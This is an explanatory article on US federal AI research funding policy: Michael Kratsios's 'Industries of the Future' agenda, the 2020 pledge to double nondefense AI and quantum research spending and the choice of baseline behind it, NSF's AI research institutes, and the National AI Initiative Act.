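# Michael Kratsios's "Industries of the Future" agenda and the pledge to double federal AI research spending

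## Kratsios, the "Industries of the Future" and how AI research money is counted

The first Trump administration (2017–2021) used the name "Industries of the Future" for five fields in which it wanted the United States to lead: artificial intelligence (AI), quantum information science (QIS), 5G and advanced communications, biotechnology, and advanced manufacturing. QIS is research that uses quantum physics for computing, communication and measurement, and 5G is the fifth generation of mobile networks. Michael Kratsios, the US chief technology officer, argued for these fields before Congress and the public, and in February 2020 the White House pledged to double nondefense federal research spending on two of them, AI and QIS. Judging that pledge requires knowing who controls federal research money and how agencies decide which spending counts as AI research.

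Kratsios worked in the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the White House office that advises the president on science and coordinates research policy across agencies. He was deputy chief technology officer in July 2018, when i360Gov summarized an interview with him. The White House's *Speeches, Testimony, and Interviews* lists him as deputy assistant to the president for technology policy in February and May 2019, and as chief technology officer from September, when IndustryWeek gave him both titles. Kelvin Droegemeier ran OSTP at the time. Kratsios became its director in 2025 and still held the post in November 2026, when Donovan (2026) disagreed with his views on research funding in *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?*

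A chief technology officer can influence the president's budget request but has little control over what happens to it afterward. According to the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD Supplement to the President’s FY2020 Budget* (2019), a yearly report on federal computing research, OSTP advises the president and helps the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) review research spending. Agency heads draft their requests, OMB assembles them into the president's budget, and Congress decides how much to appropriate, often with little regard for what Federal News Network's *Trump budget projects doubling federal AI research spending by FY 2022* called "largely symbolic budget requests". Kratsios could therefore press for AI to rank high in the request and publish figures about it, but he could not move money from one agency to another.

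### The five fields and the case for them

The phrase "industries of the future" came from Trump's State of the Union address of February 5, 2019, in which he asked Congress for new infrastructure spending, "including investments in the cutting edge industries of the future". Two days later the White House turned the phrase into a program with a fact sheet, *America Will Dominate the Industries of the Future* (2019), which listed four technologies: AI, advanced manufacturing, quantum information science and 5G. The list was the same in September. Biotechnology had been added by January 15, 2020, when Kratsios testified to the Senate commerce committee (Kratsios, *Industries of the Future*, 2020). All five fields appear in the White House's fact sheet for the next budget, *Advancing United States Leadership in the Industries of the Future*.

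Kratsios dated the effort to the summer of 2017, when the White House held an event on emerging technologies with academics and company leaders. The "Industries of the Future" label was thus applied to work already under way, and that work differed by field. Much of the 5G work he described to the senators consisted of auctioning radio spectrum and easing construction on federal land. For biotechnology, he cited simpler regulation as well as research. The doubling pledge covered only AI and QIS.

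Kratsios told the committee that the five fields would "shape the U.S. workforce", "sustain our nation's prosperity" and "strengthen our national security". He said the government could help through fundamental research, workforce development, "light-touch regulation" and work with other countries.

The second part of his case concerned China. In a speech in Washington on September 10, 2019 (*Remarks By Michael Kratsios, U.S. CTO, at Center for Data Innovation Forum*), Kratsios said that "China is working to catch up" but complained that people who compared the two governments' AI spending were comparing "apples to oranges". American figures, he said, cover only research and development (R&D) and one year at a time, with no "aspirational expenditures or cryptic funding mechanisms". He preferred to compare companies. By his figures, the United States had roughly 2,000 AI companies, more than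 twice as many as its closest competitor, and its large technology firms had spent about six times as much on AI research as foreign ones in the past year.

Kratsios justified government funding with a standard economist's argument, that federal money has "a central role" in research "where there is little or no commercial incentive". Companies underfund early research because they cannot be sure of profiting from it, so the government pays for it, universities do much of it, and industry develops what works. In 2018, in the interview that i360Gov summarized, he described American innovation as "one part federal funding", one part private sector and one part academia. This is a reasonable argument about what public money should buy, but it gives no reason to double spending rather than choose some other amount.

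Kratsios has since shifted his emphasis. According to Donovan, Kratsios claimed in an October 2026 interview that science is slowing down and that the private sector needs to play a bigger role in it. Donovan thinks the evidence for a slowdown is relatively weak.

### Executive Order 13859

Trump signed Executive Order 13859, "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", on February 11, 2019, six days after the State of the Union. It launched the American AI Initiative, a national strategy that also covered access to government data, regulation, technical standards, job training and the protection of American technology from rivals. At *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*, an event held by the Washington think tank CSIS, Kratsios called it the country's first executive order on AI and traced the administration's 2025 AI plan back to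 it.

Section 4 of the White House's *Executive Order 13859* (2019) required the heads of agencies that fund AI research to treat AI as a research priority in their budget proposals for fiscal year (FY) 2020 and later years. (The US government's fiscal year runs from October 1 to September 30 and is named for the year in which it ends.) The agency heads also had to "budget an amount for AI R&D that is appropriate for this prioritization", but the order set no specific funding goals, as Bloomberg News' *Trump signs order prioritizing AI research spending* (2019) noted. Agencies had to follow the order only as far as their missions and existing law allowed, and section 10 made all of it "subject to the availability of appropriations". The order could change what agencies requested, but it could not provide the money.

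The reporting rules were stronger. Each year, after the president's budget went to Congress, agency heads had to explain to OMB and OSTP how they would prioritize AI. Then, within 90 days of Congress approving their funding, they had to list the programs concerned and estimate the spending on each. Both reports had to go through the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program (NITRD), which Congress set up in 1991 to coordinate computing research across agencies. NITRD also publishes the budget supplement, a yearly report to Congress.

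The order set up a single reporting channel and defined AI very broadly, from core techniques through prototypes and applications to data sets and standards. It left NITRD and the agencies to work out the method for counting AI spending. NITRD later described the order as having "required a standardized approach", which is stricter than the text.

### Request, enacted, actual

A lot of reporting on research budgets confuses authorizations with appropriations. An authorization is a law that permits a program and may name a sum for it, but only an appropriation supplies the money. In December 2018, Trump signed the National Quantum Initiative Act, which authorized QIS research and new research centers. Kratsios told the senators that the funding for the centers came a year later, in the appropriations package of December 2019.

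The yearly budget then produces three numbers for the same activity. The request is what the president asks for. The enacted figure is what agencies expect to spend once Congress has voted the money, and the actual figure is what they report afterwards. Take the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the country's university research, and its spending in FY2020 on research whose main purpose is AI:

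| Stage | NSF, FY2020 | All nondefense agencies, FY2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | $245.6 million | $654.4 million |
| Enacted | $264.9 million | $654.9 million |
| Actual | $315.4 million | $797.5 million |

The request comes from the National Science and Technology Council's supplement of September 2019, the enacted figure from NITRD's supplement a year later, and the actual figure from NITRD (2021). NSF's actual figure was 28 percent above the request, not counting another $4.2 million of pandemic relief that the foundation reported separately.

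An agency can spend more on AI than the "enacted" amount because Congress did not vote on that amount. Congress funds NSF through broad accounts, and the foundation then works out how much will go to AI. The enacted figure is therefore a forecast, and its column heading is "Enacted Estimate" in AIwire's *White House Releases New Federal AI and QIS Investment Numbers* (2020), a reprint of an OSTP release. Comparisons between years have to use the same stage in both, because comparing one year's request with another year's actual spending can make spending appear to grow when it didn't, or hide growth that occurred.

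### Core AI and AI crosscut

NITRD sorts computing research into categories and asks each agency to put every dollar in one of them. AI first got its own category in the FY2020 report. Because plenty of AI research happens inside projects about something else, NITRD also counts AI spending in the other categories. It now calls the money in the AI category core AI and the AI money in other categories AI crosscut.

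Core AI is spending whose main purpose is AI research, such as work on general methods for machine vision. AI crosscut is the AI share of spending in the other categories. For example, a project to build a robot that uses machine vision belongs under robotics, and the agency reports how much of its robotics money counts as AI.

Federal Budget IQ's *White House Report Increases Focus on AI* (2019) broke down the $119.5 million that the Department of Energy's Office of Science requested for AI in FY2020. Core AI accounted for $71 million, large-scale computing facilities and applications for $38.7 million, and research toward new high-capability computers for $9.8 million. So the office also counted about 40 percent of its AI request as something else, and people outside the agency can't easily check such a split.

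### The first count

Kratsios announced the first agency-by-agency count in his speech of September 10, 2019. The National Science and Technology Council put the president's FY2020 request for nondefense AI R&D at $973.5 million: $654.4 million of core AI and $319.1 million in the other categories. Grouped by department or agency, in millions of dollars, the request looked like this:

| Agency | Core AI | AI crosscut | Total |
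|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | 245.6 | 242.0 | 487.6 |
| National Institutes of Health | 202.5 | 0.0 | 202.5 |
| Department of Energy | 108.0 | 54.4 | 162.4 |
| Food and Drug Administration | 38.5 | 0.0 | 38.5 |
| Department of Homeland Security | 15.1 | 15.4 | 30.5 |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | 20.3 | 3.5 | 23.8 |
| All others | 24.4 | 3.8 | 28.2 |
| **Total** | **654.4** | **319.1** | **973.5** |

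NSF accounts for half. The Defense Department is not included because it does not publish its AI research total. Kratsios said that its visible programs, including those of its research agency DARPA, came to "nearly another $1 billion".

He also used the new number to argue that spending had grown. In 2016, he said, the government had spent about $1 billion on AI research including defense, and now it had nearly that much without defense. But the report he was releasing included a warning that its AI figures were "not comparable to any prior-year reports of AI investments", because NITRD had changed both what counted as AI and how agencies reported it. Part of any increase over 2016 could come from agencies counting money that they had not called AI before. The 2016 figure was also money spent, while the $973.5 million was a request that Congress had not yet acted on. Spending on nondefense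 AI research may well have grown a good deal in those three years, but comparing these two numbers can't show whether it did.

The supplement allows a fairer comparison because it gives core AI spending for three years under one definition. Agencies spent $560.3 million in FY2018 and expected to spend $644.2 million in FY2019, a rise of 15 percent. For FY2020, the first budget that the executive order covered, the president requested $654.4 million, a rise of less than 2 percent. The same request would have cut computing research as a whole by about 3.5 percent, so AI got priority mostly by being spared the cuts.

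Even those core figures were uncertain. A year later NITRD published actual spending for FY2019, and some agencies' numbers had changed sharply. Core AI spending at the National Institutes of Health fell from an estimated $236.7 million to $52 million, with a further $135 million now listed as crosscut. The Department of Agriculture's rose from $1.3 million to $45.1 million. Kratsios had released the estimates with only three weeks left in FY2019, so most of the difference must come from agencies reclassifying their research rather than changing what they funded. The changes largely canceled out across agencies, and the core total fell only slightly, from $644.2 million to $627.7 million.

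## The February 2020 pledge to double AI and quantum research spending

On February 10, 2020, the day it released the FY2021 budget request, the White House committed in a fact sheet on research to double nondefense R&D spending on AI and quantum information science by 2022. In a second fact sheet, on the Industries of the Future, it measured the increases from the president's FY2020 budget, so the baseline was what Trump had requested a year earlier, even though Congress had since approved more.

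The AI baseline was the $973.5 million that Kratsios had announced in September 2019, which doubles to $1.947 billion. Officials rounded this to $2 billion and set a QIS target of $860 million, according to Axios' *Trump wants to double quantum, AI R&D budgets*. OSTP later gave the QIS baseline as $435 million, which would double to $870 million, a negligible difference. The QIS baseline also included Defense Department money, as OSTP acknowledged in a footnote that AIwire reprinted, so "nondefense" strictly describes only the AI half of the pledge.

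Together the two targets meant about $1.4 billion a year in extra research money by FY2022. Total federal R&D at the time was about $156 billion a year.

### The FY2021 request by agency

The White House named four agencies that would get more money for AI. *Trump Seeks Familiar Science Cuts, Favors ‘Future’ Industries* (Thomas, Ambrose and Schwarber, 2020) lists a fifth, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

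| Agency | AI request, FY2021 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | More than $830 million | Research grants and interdisciplinary institutes |
| Department of Energy, Office of Science | $125 million | AI research |
| Department of Agriculture | $100 million | Competitive grants for farm technology, "including AI" |
| National Institutes of Health | $50 million | New research on chronic diseases using AI and related methods |
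| NIST | $25 million | Part of a $51 million program of measurement tools and testbeds |

Most of the QIS money would go to the Energy Department's Office of Science ($237 million) and NSF. The request also included $25 million for early research on a "quantum internet", a network of linked quantum computers and devices. The Defense Department's AI programs would grow too, but they fell outside the pledge.

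Published figures for NSF differ. Both White House fact sheets list $830 million for AI, while Federal News Network and VentureBeat, which covered the officials' press call, reported $850 million. The lower number is probably right, because it is 70 percent above NSF's FY2020 request of $487.6 million, roughly the increase that everyone cited. For NSF's quantum research, the White House gave $230 million in one fact sheet and "over $210 million" in the other, and described both as a doubling.

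Two of the other increases are hard to interpret. One is for AI research at the Office of Science, which the White House said would grow by $54 million to $125 million. That implies a baseline of $71 million, which covered only the core AI part of the office's FY2020 request. With the AI crosscut included, the request was $119.5 million. The White House didn't specify whether the $125 million also included the crosscut. If it did, the real increase was less than $6 million.

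The baseline for Agriculture's increase was almost certainly too low. By August, the department's AI request had become $112 million, up from $4 million the year before, according to AI Business' *White House to increase non-defense AI spending to $1.5b in 2021*. That increase is a fifth of the government-wide increase over the FY2020 request. But NITRD reported that summer that Agriculture had already spent $45.1 million on core AI in FY2019, so a good part of the growth must come from the department counting research it had left out of the baseline.

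### How the baseline changes the picture

OSTP published government-wide figures on August 14, 2020, in its *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum Information Science Research and Development Summary*. They allow a comparison of the FY2021 request with the previous request and with the money Congress had provided. The last row gives the same comparison for all federal R&D.

| | FY2020 request | FY2020 enacted | FY2021 request | Change from FY2020 request | Change from FY2020 enacted |
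|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $973.5 million | $1.118 billion | $1.503 billion | +54% | +34% |
| QIS | $435 million | $579 million | $699 million | +61% | +21% |
| All federal R&D | about $134 billion | $156.0 billion | $142.2 billion | +6% | −8.8% |

The AI increase is more than a third smaller, and the QIS increase about two-thirds smaller, when measured from the enacted estimate. Congress approved the FY2020 money in December 2019, two months before the pledge. By these figures, it had already supplied about 15 percent of the promised AI increase and a third of the promised QIS increase. Some of that may reflect how spending was counted, since the QIS baseline covered only four agencies. Doubling the enacted amounts would have required about $2.24 billion for AI and $1.16 billion for QIS.

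Using the request as the baseline was excusable in February, because nobody had yet added up what agencies would spend on AI out of their FY2020 appropriations. Kratsios told reporters that the count was "extraordinarily complicated and taxing on the agencies to pull together". That reason no longer applied by August, when OSTP published the enacted estimate but kept the request as the baseline.

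OSTP said in August that the administration was "on track" to double spending by FY2022. The claim was based on Trump's FY2021 request of $1.503 billion, which was slightly more than halfway from $973.5 million to double that amount. Congress had not yet voted on that request, and the only figures that reflected a vote by Congress were the FY2020 enacted estimates.

The same choice of baseline mattered more for the total R&D budget. The White House advertised its $142.2 billion proposal as a 6 percent increase over Trump's previous budget request. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2020) compared it with the $156.0 billion enacted for FY2020 and found a cut of 8.8 percent, or 10.6 percent after inflation. VentureBeat reported the 6 percent as a year-on-year increase in funding. Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Democrat who chaired the House science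 committee, called the 6 percent claim "a creative use of math" at a hearing on February 27 (the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *A Review of the Administration's Federal Research and Development Budget Proposal* (2020)). Droegemeier, OSTP's director, repeated the figure at the hearing but said he was comparing the proposal with the previous request.

### The dispute over cuts and adequacy

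Hardly anyone objected to spending more on AI and quantum research. ITIF (2020), a technology policy think tank, called the increases "urgently needed" because rivals from Europe to Asia were spending heavily on the same fields. Vanian (2020), in *White House proposes big increase in A.I. and quantum spending*, quoted Sridhar Tayur of Carnegie Mellon University, who argued that companies such as Google and Facebook do AI research "that benefits their business models" and leave the fundamental work to government. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution also supported the investment in AI, but worried about a budget in which "one hand gives while the other hand takes away".

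Trump also proposed cutting NSF by 6.5 percent, the National Institutes of Health by 7 percent and the Energy Department's Office of Science by 17 percent. The proposed one-year cut to all federal R&D, including defense, was $13.8 billion, about ten times the increase the White House was promising for AI and QIS over two years. Martijn Rasser of the Center for a New American Security said it was "rolling the dice" to put so much on two fields, and asked about genomics and biotechnology, which was itself one of the Industries of the Future. He also said the coronavirus made it a bad time to cut medical research.

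The Computing Research Association's (CRA) *President’s Budget Proposes Big Cuts to R&D, but Big Boost to AI/Quantum* (2020) called the research request as a whole "not supportable", even though computing researchers would receive much of the new money. CRA argued that the cuts could slow progress in AI and QIS themselves, because quantum computing needs advances in materials science, AI developers need ethical guidance informed by social science, and research grants in every field train the technical workforce.

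CRA didn't estimate the size of these effects, but specific proposed cuts supported the argument about training. NSF's main graduate fellowship program would have shrunk by 20 percent, to 1,600 places a year, according to *Trump's new budget cuts all but a favored few science programs*, a news report reprinted by Research!America. Computing was the only NSF research directorate that would have grown. Thomas and colleagues reported that NIST would have eliminated 391 positions, about 350 of them scientific, while expanding its AI work.

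Droegemeier's main answer was that the administration was "placing our money on things that are extremely important". He suggested that industry and universities could pay for lower-priority research. This is hard to reconcile with Kratsios's case for federal funding, since companies were already investing heavily in AI and had much less reason to fund polar science or high-energy physics, both of which Trump wanted to cut. When a reporter on the press call asked about climate research, Droegemeier declined to go beyond AI and QIS. He emphasized AI and QIS again two weeks later when House members pressed him about the cuts, according to Bordelon (2020), in *As White House fixates on China threats, other research priorities languish*.

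The cuts were unlikely to happen, since Congress had rejected similar ones three years running. Still, CRA warned that the request gave a blueprint to any members who wanted to back AI and quantum research while cutting research spending overall. The larger problem was a 2019 budget deal that let domestic spending grow by only $2.5 billion in FY2021. The AI request alone was $385 million above the enacted estimate, about 15 percent of that increase. In Scientific American's *NASA Soars and Others Plummet in Trump's Budget Proposal*, science policy consultant Tim Clancy said that lawmakers might have to cut other programs to pay for AI and quantum research. The trade-off that critics disliked could therefore have occurred in a milder form even if Congress ignored Trump's cuts.

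Other critics thought the government was spending too little overall. Peter McPherson, president of the Association of Public and Land-grant Universities, said the request "falls far short of the investment needed" to keep the country's economic lead. Droegemeier told the House committee that the United States spent about $580 billion on R&D in 2018, counting companies, universities and nonprofits as well as government. Kratsios had made a similar point about AI in 2019, preferring to compare the two countries' companies rather than their governments. Private spending is a fair answer to the charge that the country as a whole is falling behind in AI, but a weaker one on early-stage research, where companies spend too little.

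### What the president's science advisers recommended

The administration's advisers soon proposed much larger sums. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel that included executives from IBM, Dow and Bank of America, approved a report on the Industries of the Future on June 30, 2020. Its main recommendation was to raise nondefense AI research spending from about $1 billion in FY2020 to $10 billion by 2030, according to a summary by the lobbying firm Lewis-Burke.

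PCAST's tenfold increase over ten years requires growth of about 26 percent a year, slower than the roughly 41 percent needed to double spending in two years. The White House target for FY2022 was therefore ahead of PCAST's path, but PCAST expected growth to continue for another eight years.

Schwarber (2020), in *PCAST Delivers Roadmap to Spur ‘Industries of the Future’*, described the other main proposals:

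- $1 billion over five years for NSF to set up at least one AI institute in every state
- $500 million over five years for national quantum computing facilities that outside researchers could use
- a set of "Industries of the Future Institutes", run by the Energy Department, each with several hundred to a few thousand researchers from government, industry and universities
- enough money for NSF to offer a graduate fellowship to every computer science undergraduate with sufficiently high grades

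The last of these contradicted the budget request, which would have cut the same fellowships by a fifth. Droegemeier promised the report would not "sit on a shelf" and said the administration was already considering many of its recommendations for the FY2022 request. Trump lost the election that November, and the Biden administration wrote the detailed FY2022 request.

### Congress asks for a plan

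Senators had proposed similar spending goals almost four weeks before the pledge. On January 14, 2020, Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate commerce committee, introduced the Industries of the Future Act with one Republican and two Democratic cosponsors. Kratsios praised the bill when he testified the next day.

MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that the bill aimed to steer "tens of billions" of dollars into research. The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Industries of the Future Act of 2020* (2020) includes a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the bill would cost less than $500,000 over five years. The estimate was so much lower because the bill only required OSTP to write a report and the president to set up an advisory council. Congress would have to appropriate any research money later.

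Congress put a version of the bill into the defense authorization act for FY2021, which became law on January 1, 2021. Section 9412, reproduced in the legal database AGORA as *Industries of the Future Act of 2020*, gave OSTP 120 days to send Congress a plan to double baseline spending on AI and QIS by FY2022. OSTP also had to plan for $10 billion a year across all the Industries of the Future by FY2025. Congress didn't require the doubling itself or authorize any money for it.

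The Biden administration inherited the task of planning the increase. In May 2021, OSTP's *Interim Progress Report on the Industries of the Future Act of 2020* (2021) confirmed the $973.5 million and $435 million baselines and postponed the plan until after the detailed FY2022 budget. OSTP (2022) gave its full reply in April 2022, halfway through that fiscal year. It switched the baseline to actual FY2019 spending and reported that the combined FY2022 request for AI and QIS was 63 percent higher, but it didn't explain how the government would reach 100 percent.

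The $10 billion goal was easier to meet. OSTP expanded the list of Industries of the Future from five fields to thirteen and added up all federal spending on computing, quantum and nanotechnology research, while acknowledging that it counted some projects more than once. By this count, spending had already reached $11.3 billion in FY2020, before Congress asked for the plan.

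## The AI research institutes and the National AI Initiative Act

The administration needed Congress to double AI spending, but it could announce new research centers with money that agencies already had. The National Science Foundation launched the National AI Research Institutes in October 2019, four months before the pledge. Gibson's *New NSF AI Research Institutes to push forward the frontiers* lists the departments of Agriculture, Homeland Security and Transportation as the foundation's partners.

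An institute is a team of researchers from several universities who work on one theme under a shared grant. One university leads the team, which also trains students and works with companies and government agencies. NSF expected to give each institute up to $20 million over five years. Other agencies and private partners fund some institutes wholly or in part. NSF's *AI Institutes Hill Day Booklet* (2023) lists Accenture, Amazon, Google, IBM, Intel and the Simons Foundation.

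The idea came from researchers as well as the White House. In August 2019, a group of more than 100 researchers published a 20-year plan for AI research that recommended, among other things, a set of multi-university centers for long-term work (Wright, 2020, *NSF Advances Artificial Intelligence Research with New Nationwide Institutes*).

### The first seven institutes

On August 26, 2020, the White House, NSF and the Energy Department announced more than $1 billion for 12 AI and quantum research centers. Seven of the 12 were AI institutes, but they accounted for only $140 million, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *NSF and DOE will lead $1B federal plan* (2020). NSF committed $100 million to five institutes and the Agriculture Department $40 million to two, or $20 million per institute.

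| Theme | Lead university | Funder |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy AI for weather, climate and coastal oceanography | Oklahoma | NSF |
| Foundations of machine learning | Texas at Austin | NSF |
| AI "partners" for students working in groups | Colorado Boulder | NSF |
| Discovering and making new molecules | Illinois Urbana-Champaign | NSF |
| AI and fundamental physics | MIT | NSF |
| Food systems, from plant breeding to nutrition | California, Davis | Agriculture |
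| Farm labor, livestock, crops and soil | Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Agriculture |

Kratsios said the institutes would set "some of the best minds in the country" to work on its "grandest challenges". NSF called its share the country's "most significant federal investment in AI research and workforce development to date". But the seven grants together averaged $28 million a year, and NSF was already spending more than $500 million a year on AI research. Doubling nondefense AI spending would have required about $970 million more a year, roughly 35 times the institutes' annual cost.

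The Oklahoma institute, AI2ES, is a good example of what the money bought. Weather forecasters already used AI to find patterns in large data sets, but they needed to know when to trust the results. AI2ES brought together AI researchers, atmospheric and ocean scientists, and specialists in explaining risk to the public. They studied how algorithms turn raw data into a forecast and how to tell people how reliable it is. Eight other organizations took part, including the University of Washington and Del Mar College, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *FY2025 National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes* (2024).

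Training students was a large part of the work. Philippe Tissot, one of the institute's leaders, told FedScoop in *An AI weather lab lost NSF funding* that the grant supported about 50 students at Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi alone, and that they gave more than 100 presentations as first authors. Ten of the students had come from a community college.

In 2025 NSF declined to renew AI2ES's grant. The institute's director, Amy McGovern, said the decision "destroys AI2ES", because a large grant brings together people who wouldn't normally collaborate, and small awards to one or two researchers can't replace it. Alan Gerard, a retired government meteorologist, worried about the loss of trained scientists and thought the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) might rely more on private companies. NSF gave AI2ES a year to finish spending its original grant and said further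 awards "remain possible, subject to appropriations".

NSF didn't explain the decision, and there is no direct evidence that AI2ES lost its money because it studied climate. The administration was, however, cutting NSF grants at the time, including some on environmental justice, and had proposed closing NOAA's research office.

### Later groups and the number still running

In 2020, NSF expected to fund about eight more institutes for $160 million. The next group was larger, with 11 institutes and $220 million, and extended the network to 40 states and the District of Columbia.

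| Announced | New institutes | Sum | Examples of themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 7 | $140 million | See above |
| July 2021 | 11 | $220 million | Care of older adults, online education, wireless networks, farming |
| May 2023 | 7 | $140 million | Cybersecurity, neuroscience, trust in AI, speech therapy for children |
| September 2024 | 2 | $40 million | Astronomy, with the Simons Foundation |
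| July 2025 | 2 | $100 million, including three renewals and a coordinating hub | Materials, AI assistants |

The 2024 figures come from *NSF Announces $100M for AI Research Institutes* (Griffin, 2026). The $100 million for 2025 is only partly federal money, because NSF announced it jointly with Capital One and Intel. Three of the five institutes in that announcement were existing ones starting a second term: the Texas institute, the Colorado institute and the Illinois molecule institute.

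The groups add up to 29 institutes. NSF AIVO (2025), the network's coordinating hub, gave the same number in July 2025 and said about 1,000 faculty, students and staff worked in them. In September 2026, Granted's *NSF Renewed Two AI Institutes and Let a Third Die* (2026) still put the network at roughly 29. That figure counts every institute ever created, including AI2ES, so the number still funded in 2026 is probably somewhat lower. The two Agriculture Department institutes from 2020 may also have finished, since their five-year terms would have ended in 2025 and the department budgeted nothing for them in FY2024 or FY2025.

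The network has also stopped growing, at least for now. The grant-writing software company Granted reported that NSF's last call for new institutes covered FY2024 and FY2025 and that NSF had not issued another. In 2026 NSF instead renewed two existing institutes. MIT's physics institute will get about $24.9 million over five years, and an optimization institute led by Georgia Tech, which dates from 2021, will get $20 million through 2031.

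### Yearly budgets

The announced sums cover several years and sometimes include company money, so they are a poor guide to annual federal spending. NITRD's figures for the NSF-led institutes, which include other federal agencies' contributions, are a better guide. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Request | Enacted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | | | 96.2 |
| 2022 | | | 77.9 |
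| 2023 | | 91.9 | 118.5 |
| 2024 | 110.1 | 69.0 | |
| 2025 | 72.3 | | |

The budget fell by $49.5 million after FY2023, but much of the drop probably reflects the timing of the Agriculture Department's grant payments. NITRD recorded $40 million from the department in FY2023 and only $8 million in FY2024, which accounts for $32 million of the drop. According to the National Science and Technology Council, each of the department's five institutes received $8 million in FY2023. A $20 million grant over five years averages $4 million a year, so the department seems to have paid two years' worth at once.

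The Biden administration requested $110.1 million for FY2024, but after Congress voted, agencies expected to spend 37 percent less. According to NITRD, NSF requested $74 million and later planned for $52.3 million. NIST's contribution fell from $10 million to $1.3 million. For FY2025 the administration requested $72.3 million, little more than the reduced FY2024 amount.

The institutes are the most visible part of federal AI research, but even in FY2023, their best year in this table, they received less than 4 percent of the money that agencies counted as AI research.

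### What the institutes have achieved

Most of the published evidence comes from NSF and the institutes themselves. MIT's physics institute, IAIFI, reports more than 300 peer-reviewed papers and 200 software packages since 2020. The Georgia Tech institute reported more than 250 publications and 12 technology transfers in its first term. NSF says more than 6,000 middle-school students and educators have benefited from the Colorado institute's classroom tools and lessons.

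NSF's most impressive claim is that researchers at the Texas institute did work on diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, that went into the widely used Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux. If that is right, the institute has had a large effect outside universities. But NSF doesn't say how much the institute's work contributed to those models, which matters because many companies and universities were working on diffusion models at the same time.

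None of these figures allows a comparison with other ways of spending the money. The same $20 million could have paid for dozens of ordinary grants, which would also have produced papers and trained students. McGovern argues that big teams do work that separate small ones can't. This seems plausible for a project that needs meteorologists, computer scientists and experts on public communication, but less obvious for research on the theory of machine learning. Testing the argument would require comparing the institutes with similar researchers who had smaller grants.

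Renewal is at least a test of quality. The original calls for proposals did not promise a second term. According to Granted, an institute has to submit a new proposal by October of its fifth year, and NSF sends it to outside reviewers, who may also see the institute's annual evaluations. NSF has renewed four of the five institutes it funded in 2020, all except AI2ES. But it keeps its peer reviews confidential, so outsiders can't see how good the reviewers thought the research was.

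### How the National AI Initiative Act became law

The institutes started as an ordinary NSF program, which a later administration could have dropped. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 gave a legal basis to the institutes and to much of what the White House had set up by executive order.

The Act grew out of bills in both chambers. Senators Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Rob Portman, a Republican, introduced one in May 2019. Leaders of the House science committee from both parties introduced H.R. 6216 in March 2020. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) cites H.R. 6216 as the source of the Act. Congress then put the text into the defense authorization act for FY2021, which also contained the Industries of the Future Act.

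On December 23, 2020, Trump vetoed the defense bill that contained the Act because he wanted Congress to repeal a legal protection for online platforms and objected to renaming military bases that honored Confederates. His objections did not concern AI research. The House voted to override the veto, and the Senate followed on January 1, 2021. Eleven days later, the White House cited the Act as proof of "strong bipartisan support for the Administration's longstanding effort" on AI, without mentioning the veto.

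### What the Act kept and what it added

Much of the Act put existing policy into law, as the White House said, but the items in the last four rows of the table are mostly new.

| Subject | Before the Act | Under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy | American AI Initiative, based on an executive order | National AI Initiative, based on a statute |
| Coordination among agencies | Select Committee on AI, formed in 2018 | A larger committee that oversees the initiative |
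| AI institutes | NSF program | Program in law, with conditions and yearly reports |
| Research strategy | White House update in 2019 | Regular updates |
| Count of AI spending | Yearly, under the executive order | Yearly, by law, with separate figures for the institutes |
| Central office | None | National AI Initiative Office |
| Outside advice | No standing AI committee | National AI Advisory Committee |
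| Computing power and data for researchers | Agencies gave AI users priority | Task force on a National AI Research Resource |
| Risks from AI | NIST worked on technical standards | NIST also writes a voluntary risk framework |

The conditions on the institutes are fairly broad. Each must involve several universities and both public and private partners, train students and workers, and address the ethical, social, safety and security implications of its research. The first seven already met most of these conditions, so the Act probably did more to protect the program than to change their research. The Act also authorized money for AI research, but an authorization does not itself provide funding.

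Work on some of the Act's additions has continued since the administration that inherited them left office. One is the research resource, which is meant to give university researchers computing power and data that they could not otherwise afford. The Act required only a task force to study the idea, although FedScoop's *National AI Initiative Office launched by White House* reported that it required the resource itself. NSF started a pilot version in 2024 and has since announced an operations center for it. Congress has yet to establish the resource in law, though a House bill reintroduced in 2025 would do so.

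NIST's framework has become a common reference for organizations that want to manage the risks of AI systems. The second Trump administration has kept it but recommended removing its references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The recommendation appeared in the July 2025 AI plan, which Kratsios's office led.

The House science committee now plans to reauthorize the Act. It scheduled a hearing for January 14, 2026, to help prepare that legislation, with Kratsios as the only witness.

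### The National AI Initiative Office

The Act gave the new office a modest job and no power over agency budgets. Its staff were to support the interagency and advisory committees and answer questions from agencies, companies and universities about federal AI work. They were also to hold public events and help agencies and businesses adopt the results of federal research.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy launched the National AI Initiative Office on January 12, 2021, eight days before the administration ended, and said it would oversee and implement the national AI strategy. Lynne Parker, the deputy chief technology officer, became its founding director. Kratsios said the office would be "integral to the federal government's AI efforts for many years to come".

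The Biden administration kept the office but soon merged part of its work with NITRD's. The Act required a yearly report to Congress on AI programs and budgets, and from FY2022 NITRD included it in the budget supplement because the two organizations' AI work was closely connected. By November 2022 the office no longer had its own director. The National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY 2023 Budget* (2022) lists Arati Prabhakar, who was also running OSTP, in that role. The supplement's title kept the office's name through the FY2025 edition, published in November 2024.

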